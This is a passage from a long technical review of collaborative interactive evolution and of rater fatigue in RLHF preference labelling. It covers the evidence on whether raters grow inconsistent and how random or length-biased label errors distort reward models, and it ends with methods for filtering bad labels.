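They then compared a user who saw nine of their own strings and nine from peers with a lone user who saw 18 of their own. The two did about equally well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having more candidates to choose from, which a lone user can get with a bigger screen. Both setups double the number of strings the user has to look at, and Quiroz and colleagues warn that a larger display can tire people sooner.

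The simulation also favours sharing in some respects. All the simulated users have the same preferences, so a peer's favourite is always relevant, and none of them tires. With nine peers, the group makes 200 picks, while a lone user would make 20. Quiroz and colleagues tested inconsistent users in another part of the paper, but report no runs that combined inconsistency with peers. Such runs could have shown whether borrowing from peers helps an inconsistent user recover from mistakes.

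In *Towards Creative Design Using Collaborative Interactive Genetic Algorithms*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues originally developed this exchange to support creativity, not to save people effort. They designed it for teams working on floor plans, whose members could look at each other's designs and bring them into their own searches. They caution that similar scores on the string problem don't mean that a large solo display is equivalent to collaboration, because they had seen shared searches keep a wider variety of good designs.

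### Asking everyone once

Szumlanski and colleagues reduced the judging much further, because they considered rating every generation tedious. In their cartoon-character experiment, each user chose one of eight options for each of 12 traits, such as hats, eye colour, curiosity and ego. The program then ran on its own for 100 generations, using a formula to score how well each new character matched the users' choices.

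They tried two formulas. For each of a character's traits, the popularity formula gave one point for every user who had requested it. The inclusive formula rewarded a close match with any user's design, but also gave a generous score for matching one or two traits, so that no user's design would be left out completely. Matching one of a user's traits earned nine points, while matching four earned only four and matching all 12 earned 12.

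Each day, the users voted for the best of six characters. Two came from each formula, one combined the most popular option for every trait, and one came from averaging everyone's choices. Ten people took part for five days, then a different ten took part for seven days and were allowed to skip days.

| How the program made the characters | Characters on each ballot | Votes, first group | Votes, second group |
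|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, popularity formula | 2 | 18 | 13 |
| Evolution, inclusive formula | 2 | 17 | 21 |
| Simple counting and averaging | 2 | 15 | 17 |

Szumlanski and colleagues point out that the evolved characters received at least twice as many votes as the others, but there were also twice as many of them on the ballot. Random voting would have given them about 67% of the votes, and they received 70% in the first group and 67% in the second. The votes are therefore no real evidence that people preferred the evolved characters to those made by simple arithmetic.

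Viewing times are a little more favourable. The first group spent 68% of its viewing time on evolved characters, about what one would expect from their number, but the second group spent 83%. This is hard to interpret, since people may look longer at a character because it is confusing or appears first on the page. Szumlanski and colleagues considered a position effect but thought the votes were evidence against it.

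The popularity formula is also less of an alternative to the counting method than it seems. It gives its highest score to a character with the most requested option for every trait, and the counting method had already put that character on the ballot. The evolved versions differed from that character only because the program had not finished searching.

Asking users once limits their work, but Szumlanski and colleagues didn't measure fatigue or compare the group with a lone user. They were mainly interested in resolving conflicts between people who share a system. The bigger limitation is that users have to know beforehand what they want. This is reasonable for a list of 12 traits, but interactive evolution is most useful when people can't describe a good design until they see it.

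### How much did each person still have to judge?

Most of these experiments report how good or how similar the designs were. Their set-ups also show roughly how much each person had to look at, which gives some idea of whether sharing could have made the work less tiring.

| System | What each person looked at | Comparison with a person working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder (Secretan and colleagues) | About 165 images in the median session | None |
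| Paid workers (Lehman and Miikkulainen) | 9 images per task, usually one task | None |
| Same five raters (Hall and Yaman) | 375 images | None |
| Office colours (Miki and colleagues) | About 120 designs per system | Yes, with the same people |
| Flags (Miki and colleagues) | 320 flags per run | Yes, but the solo run always came first |
| Simulated peers (Quiroz and colleagues) | 360 strings, if half came from peers | Yes, but simulated |
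| Characters (Szumlanski and colleagues) | Six characters a day, after designing one | None |

The people who exchanged favourites or rated every image together had at least as much to look at as a lone user would have. Only the single paid tasks and the one-off designs clearly reduced each person's work, and neither study included a lone user for comparison. The experiments that compared shared and solo work with real people were all designed to study agreement or new ideas, so there was little reason to check for fatigue.

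Sharing might also help by keeping people motivated, as well as by giving each person less to judge. Someone who enjoys seeing other people's designs may want to carry on for longer, and a Picbreeder user who starts from a good image may reach a satisfying one before getting bored. To detect these effects, the experiments would have needed to record when people wanted to stop, which sessions fixed at 10, 20 or 25 generations can't show.

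None of these experiments replaced people on a fixed schedule and measured whether this reduced fatigue, so the case for rotation rests mostly on arithmetic. If one person can manage 20 generations, ten people working in succession can manage 200, and Picbreeder shows that searches of that length are possible. But its users stopped whenever they liked, and nobody checked whether the tenth person in a chain judged more consistently than the first would have after 180 generations.

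## Do people who label AI outputs get worse as they go on?

There is very little public evidence on whether raters get worse as they go on. The obvious test would be to sort a large set of preference labels by how long each rater had been working and see whether raters contradicted themselves more often towards the end. The companies that collect preference labels could probably do this, but none appears to have published such a test.

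Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, expected labellers to tire and become less consistent, but they knew of no study that had tried to measure this in reinforcement learning. They found survey research in which people's answers changed greatly in the later stages.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because public datasets omit most of the data they would need. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that stressful working conditions shift raters' preferences. They note that public datasets often include timestamps, but don't reliably identify the raters and usually omit time on task, breaks and workload. In the most widely used datasets, the same person also rarely rates the same output twice, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri,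 Choi and colleagues, 2026).

### How often do raters contradict themselves?

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Seven students of English or psychology each compared the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories, about 500 words long. For every pair, they judged five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and then chose the story they preferred overall. The researchers recorded the time spent on each pair, partly to watch for fatigue.

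The students' median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, which suggests about two hours of work for the fastest and seven for the slowest. Their pace stayed steady. In a survey afterwards, four said they had felt no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

This is mildly reassuring, but a steady pace is weak evidence of steady judgement, since people can keep up their speed while paying less attention. Agreement between the students wouldn't have been much help either, because it was so close to chance that it had little room to fall. Any two of them made the same choice only 54% of the time on average, when random choices would have given 50%. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in taste between readers of closely matched stories, and all seven did agree on a few pairs with a clear difference in quality.

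Self-agreement is a better measure because it doesn't require raters to share the same taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of AI answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first judged one answer only slightly better, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 cases. Even rested raters may therefore reverse about a third of their choices. Fatigue is unlikely to explain these reversals, because participants in the main study gave only about nine usable judgements each.

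Any reversals caused by fatigue would add to these ordinary ones, so a test needs many repeated pairs. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 68% to 63%, a developer would need roughly 1,400 repeats from fresh raters and another 1,400 from tired ones. That is far more than a small study can collect, but not much for a company buying hundreds of thousands of labels.

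Raters who see a pair in the morning and again that evening may change their answer because they are tired or because they have forgotten their first one. A developer could instead show everyone the pair on Monday morning and repeat it on Tuesday, to half of the raters at the start of their shift and to the other half at the end. Both halves would have had about the same time to forget. Staggering the shifts would help to rule out an effect of the time of day.

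*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) checked the consistency of people rating how similar two AI responses were by showing them some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. The raters were highly consistent, though similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference. In preference labelling, this check would expose a tired rater who always picks the answer on the left, because they would choose a different answer on every repeat. It wouldn't expose one who always picks the longer answer, since the order doesn't affect that choice. To catch that habit, developers would have to include pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

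Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI replies. They found 683 cases where someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues favour the explanation that people often have no real preference to report. They examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the text was identical both times, and attributed 25 of them to this lack of preference. They doubt that inattention explains all the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Fatigue may have contributed, but they didn't sort the ratings by how much each person had already done.

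### Ten weeks of labelling tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) does show a clear decline, though for a different kind of label. Three students labelled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks. All three labelled every tweet, and the software recorded the time of each label.

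The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five labels to choose from, any two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that agreement also declined from batch to batch in an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets, but they did not investigate why.

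The Setswana labellers also gave the same label in longer runs as they went on. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

That is plausible, but careful labelling also produces runs. About 85% of the tweets in the final dataset are negative or neutral, and the average run would be about 1.6 tweets if tweets with that mix of labels came in random order. A batch with unusually many negative tweets could lengthen the runs even if everyone was concentrating.

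The students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. Working faster doesn't seem to have caused the disagreements. The biggest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was still high, and the students spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

Agreement depended much more on whether the students labelled a tweet at the same time. It was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on the 2,148 they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases.

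A simpler explanation may be that the students discussed the tweets. They labelled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they must have moved through the list almost in step, and perhaps they were sitting together. The software didn't show them each other's labels, and Abdulmumin and colleagues say the students worked independently, but people in the same room may well talk about a difficult tweet. If the students did, agreement would have fallen once they began working separately, even if nobody was tired.

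The university calendar is another complication. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the last with preparations for the end of the semester. By then, the first and last labels for a tweet were more than 20 days apart on average. The students may have been exhausted, but if coursework was the cause, shorter labelling sessions would not have fixed it.

Also, no student labelled the same tweet twice, so we can't tell if each student became less consistent or if they stayed consistent but began to use different criteria, for example because one had started to count sarcastic tweets as negative.

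There is less evidence for a decline within a single session. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) concludes that people who label chatbot conversations begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. The study compared a new labelling tool with a spreadsheet. Its ten participants labelled for only 50 minutes, 25 with each tool, in a session of about 75 minutes.

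The remark about fatigue is a single sentence in the conclusion, and no measurement supports it. Everyone completed more labels in the second 25 minutes than in the first, whichever tool they used first, which Henley and Piorkowski attribute to learning. This increase doesn't rule out fatigue, since they didn't report whether the later labels were less accurate. Still, the "after an hour" figure is not a sound basis for deciding when raters need a break.

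### Crowd workers who stayed for months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found almost no decline in accuracy among people who repeated the same task for weeks or months, though they had expected large declines. They analysed millions of labels from Mechanical Turk, concentrating on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks. A description or answer counted as correct if a majority of other workers judged it correct, and people who checked answers counted as accurate when they agreed with the majority.

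| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of a picture | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about pictures | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

People who checked answers also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, with no loss of accuracy. Differences between workers mattered more than changes over time. In the question-writing task, a worker's accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average. Assuming everyone would match the overall average gave an error of 6.9 points. For work like this, a developer would probably gain more from choosing good workers than from worrying about how long they have been on the project.

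About 7% of the people describing pictures settled into stock phrases that would fit almost any image, but their descriptions still counted as accurate because they were true. A rater who always picks the longer answer could similarly go unnoticed if the longer answer is usually better.

The study also provides little evidence about changes within a working day, because Hata and colleagues measured time as a share of each worker's total output. For someone who completed 400 tasks, the halfway point was task 200, whether they did it first thing in the morning or after five hours without a break. If workers got worse every afternoon and recovered every night, their accuracy could look flat from the first week to the last.

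Workers could also stop whenever they liked, which Hata and colleagues suggest as a reason for the stable results. They contrast this with US Air Force research in which airmen's mental performance got worse during long compulsory shifts. Raters with a daily quota may be less free to stop than the Mechanical Turk workers were.

Finally, checking whether the zebras in a picture have stripes is much easier than deciding which of two good answers is better, so results from the first task may not carry over to the second.

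### Consistency in repeated choice surveys

Choice surveys are closer to preference labelling because their questions have no right answers. A transport researcher might ask people to choose between a cheap, slow train and a fast, expensive one, then change the prices and journey times and ask again. Researchers have studied for decades whether people answer less consistently as these surveys go on.

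They measure consistency with a number called the scale, which multiplies the gap in value between the two options. Added to the formula for reward models, it gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(r_A − r_B))),

where s is the scale for a particular question. With a scale of 1 and a gap of 1.10, people choose the better option 75% of the time, as before. If the scale falls to 0.5, they choose it only 63% of the time, and if it rises to 1.5, they do so 84% of the time. A scale of zero would mean that they were choosing at random.

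Researchers set the scale of the first question to 1 and estimate the scales of later questions from people's answers. A scale that rises over the survey suggests that people are learning how to answer, and one that falls suggests fatigue or boredom, which researchers can't tell apart with this method.

In 1994, Bradley and Daly found that the scale fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 choices. Other researchers have often cited this result as a reason to keep surveys short. But Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, analysed several surveys from different countries, also with up to 16 choices, and found no clear downward trend in any of them. These surveys presented the questions in a different random order to each person. If the order were fixed and the hardest questions came last, the scale could fall even if nobody was tired.

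The earlier research that Hess and colleagues review is mixed. In some studies people learned first and tired later, with the turning point after six choices in one and nine in another. In another study, the sixteenth and last choice was the most reliable. *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (Savage and Waldman, 2008) compared people who answered by post with people who answered online. According to Hess and colleagues, only the online group got worse. Raters also work on screens, but the comparison is rather loose because they are doing a paid job with written instructions.

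An average can hide a minority who tire. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, reanalysed a survey about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake, allowing for different patterns in different people. They estimated that about two-thirds of respondents were stable throughout. Most of the others seemed to learn in the early questions and tire in the late ones. If a third of a company's raters went from choosing the better answer 75% of the time to 63%, and the rest stayed at 75%, the overall figure would fall only to 71%.

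Campbell and colleagues did this with a survey that was not designed to measure fatigue. A developer that knows who made each preference label, and in what order, could try something similar with its existing data. It would need an estimate of how good each answer was, perhaps from a reward model trained on other raters' labels.

Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*, also describe the evidence as mixed, and point out that repeated choices may change what people prefer as well as how consistently they choose. In a study that measures only consistency (the scale), a rater whose standard has drifted would look like one who makes more random errors.

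The main problem with applying this research to raters is that most of the surveys had fewer than 20 choices. Hess and colleagues mention one with 96, in which consistency rose and then fell. The students comparing stories made 60 overall choices and hundreds of narrower ones. Even if people can answer 16 questions without tiring, they may be less consistent by the two-hundredth.

### Telling fatigue from its look-alikes

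Several other things can make labels worse over time, or hide the fact that raters are tiring.

The pairs get harder as a model improves, because its obviously bad answers disappear and raters have to choose between two good ones.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) may have seen labellers getting worse as they went on, in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. People watched pairs of video clips and chose the better attempt, in ten rounds of 200 pairs, with 50 people judging each pair. For comparison, other copies of the figure learned from synthetic labels, made by a program that scored the clips with a fixed formula.

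The two kinds of label worked about equally well until the final round. In the training after that round, figures trained on people's labels averaged 61% of the benchmark score for standing, compared with 96% for those trained on synthetic labels. The gap was smaller for walking (80% and 91%) and running (53% and 60%). Metcalf and colleagues suggest that by the final round most of the clips looked nearly right, so people struggled to tell which was better. The test favours the synthetic labels because the formula that produced them also determined the final scores.

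Some of the other results don't fit this explanation. Agreement between the human raters rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 during training, and Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests the choices were becoming easier. In the last two rounds, people's labels matched the synthetic ones less often for walking, but slightly more often for standing and running.

Fatigue isn't an obvious explanation either. The 2,033 participants made an average of 138 judgements each and could stop at any time, so those working in the last round of training hadn't necessarily been at it for long.

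To tell whether later labels are worse because the pairs are harder or because the raters are tired, developers could mix pairs from the first round into the last one. If raters label the old pairs as well as they did before, the new pairs are probably harder. Developers could also give the late pairs to people who have just started, who should do better than the existing raters if fatigue is the cause. Within a single batch, showing each rater the pairs in a different random order is enough, as in the choice surveys.

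Changed instructions can also look like fatigue. If a developer tells its raters on a Wednesday to stop rewarding long answers, their labels from Thursday will disagree with those from Tuesday, and their self-agreement will drop suddenly. But new instructions affect all raters at once, including those who have just started, while fatigue depends on how much each person has done. Staggering the raters' start dates lets the developer compare fresh and experienced raters on the same day, under the same instructions. It would also have helped with the Setswana tweets, where all three students reached the later batches as their deadlines approached.

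If raters improve with practice as they tire, the two effects may cancel out, leaving the quality of their labels unchanged. The best way to separate the effects is probably to compare labels from before and after a night's rest, because people should keep most of what they have learned and recover from most of their tiredness. If a rater's labels improve from Monday to Friday but get worse between each morning and afternoon, both effects are probably present. A chart of weekly averages would show only the improvement.

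Careless workers may also leave, which raises the average quality of the labels even if nobody improves. Suppose five raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and another five do so 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. By the end of the day, everyone's accuracy has fallen by five percentage points, but four of the weaker raters have left. The remaining six average about 72%, which is higher than the original average.

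Hata and colleagues saw workers leave in this way in an experiment with 1,134 people. They required some workers to get 96% of the test questions right and others only 70%, and showed half of each group their scores. The stricter standard did not make people significantly more accurate. But of the 267 who had to meet the 96% standard and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%.

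Tracking each rater separately solves part of the problem, because the six who stayed in the example would each show a five-point fall. But people who tire quickly are also likely to stop early, leaving only the most resilient to measure at the end of the day. A study could reduce this bias by randomly assigning the length of each person's turn in advance, instead of letting people choose. Some would still quit early, but asking them to judge a few test pairs before they leave would give a rough idea of how well they were judging by then.

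## What do tired raters' mistakes do to a reward model?

Tired raters may sometimes record the answer they like less as the winner. If these mistakes are equally likely on every kind of pair, a reward model can tolerate many of them, though the developer has to buy more labels. Mistakes that favour one kind of answer do more damage, because the model learns that bias as if it were a real preference.

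### Labels reversed at random

Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A to answer B, and e the share of labels that raters reverse by accident. A label can favour A because the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, which has a probability of (1 − e)p. It can also favour A because the rater preferred B and slipped, which has a probability of e(1 − p). Adding the two gives

observed preference for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

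*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model of mistakes, as do many other papers. If careful raters prefer A 75% of the time and 10% of labels are reversed, the labels favour A with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 70%. The reward model then learns a score gap of 0.85 instead of 1.10. If 20% are reversed, the labels favour A 65% of the time and the learned gap is 0.62.

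| Careful raters who prefer A | Gap with no reversals | Gap with 10% reversed | Gap with 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 1.21 |

All the gaps shrink but stay in the same order, and A remains ahead in every row. This holds for any error rate below 50%. At 50%, the labels contain no information. The largest gaps shrink by the largest proportion, because with 20% of labels reversed, no answer can appear to win more than 80% of the time.

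Smaller gaps between scores still matter when developers train the language model, because training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting version. If the gaps shrink and the penalty doesn't, the model learns less from the raters. Developers can partly make up for this by weakening the penalty.

The formula suits a rater whose attention lapses. Someone who guesses on 20% of pairs reverses about 10% of their labels, because half of the guesses are right. A tired rater who still reads everything but struggles to see small differences makes most of the extra errors on close pairs, which is closer to the falling "scale" in choice surveys. These errors also shrink the gaps without changing their order.

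The reward model's ranking of answers is only reliable if the error rate is the same for every comparison. Suppose careful raters prefer A to a third answer, C, 75% of the time, and prefer B to C 80% of the time. Fresh raters compare A with C, but tired raters, who reverse 20% of their labels, compare B with C. B's apparent win rate falls to 68%, so the reward model scores A above B, although B is better. A developer who leaves all the long conversations until the end of the shift could get this distortion, even though each mistake is random.

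### How many more labels does a developer need?

For a nearly tied pair, the useful information in the labels is how far the preference is from 50%. If raters randomly reverse a fraction e of the labels, that distance is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 for 10% reversals and 0.6 for 20%. The random variation between labels hardly changes, because labels for a close pair are nearly coin tosses with or without the reversals.

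Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels. To make up for a signal 0.6 times as strong, a developer therefore needs 1/0.6², or 2.78, times as many labels. For an error rate e, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.56 when the error rate is 10%.

If careful raters prefer A 55% of the time, it takes about 270 labels for a 95% chance that the majority favours A. This rises to about 420 labels if mistakes reverse 10% of them, and 750 if mistakes reverse 20%. That is too many labels to buy for one pair, but a reward model can get a similar benefit by learning from many pairs that differ in the same way.

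Chowdhury and colleagues derived the same increase in the number of labels needed for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model but uses the same Bradley–Terry formula. Their upper limit on the trained model's error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The proof applies to a simplified language model and a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate of labelling errors.

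Simulations in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also suggest that more labels can compensate for random mistakes. Noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the results followed the same general trend as with perfect labels. The fit was slightly looser, perhaps because more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

### What happens when researchers reverse labels on purpose?

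In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the real preference labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs of chatbot answers. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with two billion.

The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the training labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one. The formula above is roughly right, as it predicts halving at about 19% for pairs with a gap of 2.2 and 25% for near ties. It is unclear whether size explains why the larger model held up better, because the two models also differ in design.

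Accuracy was much less sensitive. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and it stayed above 61% with 30% reversed. We would expect this if the gaps shrink but mostly keep their order. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a fairly large number of bad labels.

In the smaller model, the scores also became more strongly correlated with answer length as more labels were reversed. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30%. Random mistakes by raters may therefore make a reward model more dependent on an easy cue such as length, even if the raters have no new preference for it.

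Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with an undamaged reward model. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. The damaged models' own scores for the chosen answers still rose with the number of candidates, which would look like progress to a developer who had no better model to check them against.

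Mistakes on close pairs did the most harm in Wu's experiment. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps left almost no useful signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact. Tired raters probably make the most mistakes on close pairs, and even rested raters aren't very reliable on them. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences but far fewer of their slight ones. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the model the opposite preferences. A rater who guessed on close pairs would get half of them right, so the model would lose information about those pairs rather than learn the opposite.

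Another experiment, in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replaced some labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random and 72.2% with three quarters random. Since a random label is right about half the time in a two-way choice, making a quarter of the labels random is comparable to reversing about one in eight. Accuracy fell more on the harder chat questions than on the safety ones, where the better answer may be more obvious.

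### When raters make the same mistake

A tired rater might pick whichever answer is on the left, without comparing the two, on a share g of the pairs. If the developer randomises the order, A is on the left half the time, so the observed preference for A is (1 − g)p + g/2. This is the same formula as before, with an error rate of g/2, so randomising the order turns a shared preference for one side of the screen into random error about the answers.

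Raters may have little position bias to begin with. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports data in which people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time when the order was random. The three AI judges in the same study chose it significantly more often. An even split could still include some raters who favour the first answer and others who favour the second, and the data don't show whether people's choices changed as they worked.

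A habit of picking the longer answer is harder to remove, because raters favour that answer whichever side of the screen it is on. If careful raters would prefer the longer answer with probability p, and raters pick it automatically on a fraction g of pairs, its observed win rate is (1 − g)p + g. When two answers are equally good and g is 20%, the longer one wins 60% of the time and gets a score advantage of 0.41. If careful raters would prefer it only 40% of the time, it still wins 52%, so the mistakes change which answer scores higher, which random reversals could not do.

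*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that human raters preferred the longer of two answers in 60.2% of comparisons. Longer answers may often be better, so this figure doesn't measure how often length misled the raters. To blame fatigue, a developer would have to show that the figure rises the longer raters work.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. In the example with two equally good answers, 100 labels would usually put the longer one's win rate between about 50% and 70%. With 10,000 labels, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%. The estimate is still ten points above the correct 50%, and the reward model is now trained on stronger evidence for the wrong conclusion. A majority vote can increase the bias. If each of five independent raters has a 60% chance of picking the longer answer, the majority picks it 68% of the time.

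Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and directional mistakes at equal rates. They trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on two versions of HH-RLHF data, one with labels reversed at random and one with labels reversed to make shorter answers appear better. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary DPO on test pairs.

| Labels reversed | At random | According to length |
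|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels according to length did more damage than reversing 40% at random. The figures are somewhat erratic, since accuracy rose in both columns when the share of reversed labels went from 10% to 20%, but the difference between the columns is too large to dismiss. This bias may have been unusually disruptive because it ran against the common preference for longer answers. A tired rater who favoured length even more than usual might do less visible harm, because the test labels would partly share the bias.

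Cho and colleagues also tried Dr. DPO, a method designed for unreliable labels. It beat ordinary DPO at every rate of random reversals, but fell below 50% when they reversed at least 20% of labels according to length. Their own method declined more slowly, from 66.8% with the original labels to 58.3% with 20% reversed by length and 52.0% with 40%.

Some consistent shifts do less harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, shifting the labels consistently left average accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, close to the original 84.3%. Its graded labels also record how much better one answer is, so a shift may change the strength of a preference without changing which answer wins. But in simulations in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), a system that learned from people's scores for individual answers coped better with random errors than with raters who consistently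 scored too high or too low. It did worst when raters used too narrow a range of scores.

### Could strain change what raters prefer?

In a July 2026 paper, revised that September, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a more specific shared bias. They suggest that raters under sustained stress, such as from reading distressing material, start to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and validation. Raters with the same employer, schedule and material might change in the same direction.

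In their model, if a fraction f of labels comes from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing the sympathetic answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. In one of their examples, 20% of labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic answer. This three-point shift turns an even split into 53% to 47% and raises the sympathetic answer's score by 0.12.

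Training can magnify this small advantage. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds that the language model gives the sympathetic answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting version. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Real training may not reach this ideal, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the numbers in their examples still need testing.

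They also distinguish a shift in the average from correlation between raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less precise without moving it, while a persistent shift moves the average even if the raters never influence each other.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions that could test the idea:

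- Raters prefer validating answers more strongly the longer they have worked with distressing content.
- Models show the sympathetic style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on factual questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts from people in distress, affected models validate feelings far more than they suggest coping strategies or outside help.
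- On borderline safety prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support than a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires private company records. The others are about the finished models, whose style could have other causes, including a deliberate decision to make them warmer.

The planned audit would give models 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measure the style of at least five answers to each. A pilot would try these measures on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, a public model. The pilot would not test whether the raters' state affected the answers, and it would reveal little about tired people because GPT-4o, another AI model, supplied preference ratings for newly generated comparisons in Tulu's training.

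This is still a hypothesis, and no data show that the shift occurs. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from content moderators, who screen violent or abusive material, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Strain also isn't the same as fatigue from a long run of harmless pairs. But the arithmetic would apply to any state that pushes many raters in the same direction, and the usual accuracy check could miss the resulting bias. If the test labels come from raters in the same state, a reward model that copies their bias will look accurate.

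### Can developers filter out the bad labels?

If tired raters make recognisable mistakes, a developer could delete or correct them. Some methods look for suspicious labels, and others for unreliable people.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all the HH-RLHF data, used it to calculate the score gap between the two responses in each pair, then dropped the pairs with small gaps and trained again. They tested this with three open models of three or seven billion parameters. The filtered dataset was smaller but produced better-calibrated reward models and better-performing language models.

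To check whether small gaps indicated doubtful labels, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time among the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time among the fifth with the largest. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, as GPT-4 isn't an authority on what people prefer. Dropping close pairs also discards more of the data as models improve, because a growing share of the pairs left to judge are close.

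In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) keep every pair but give each label a weight. A weight of one means full trust, a half means the label has no effect, and zero means training treats it as reversed. The weight falls when the model being trained strongly disagrees with the label. When they reversed 10–30% of the labels, the method's success rate did not fall as errors increased, and it beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

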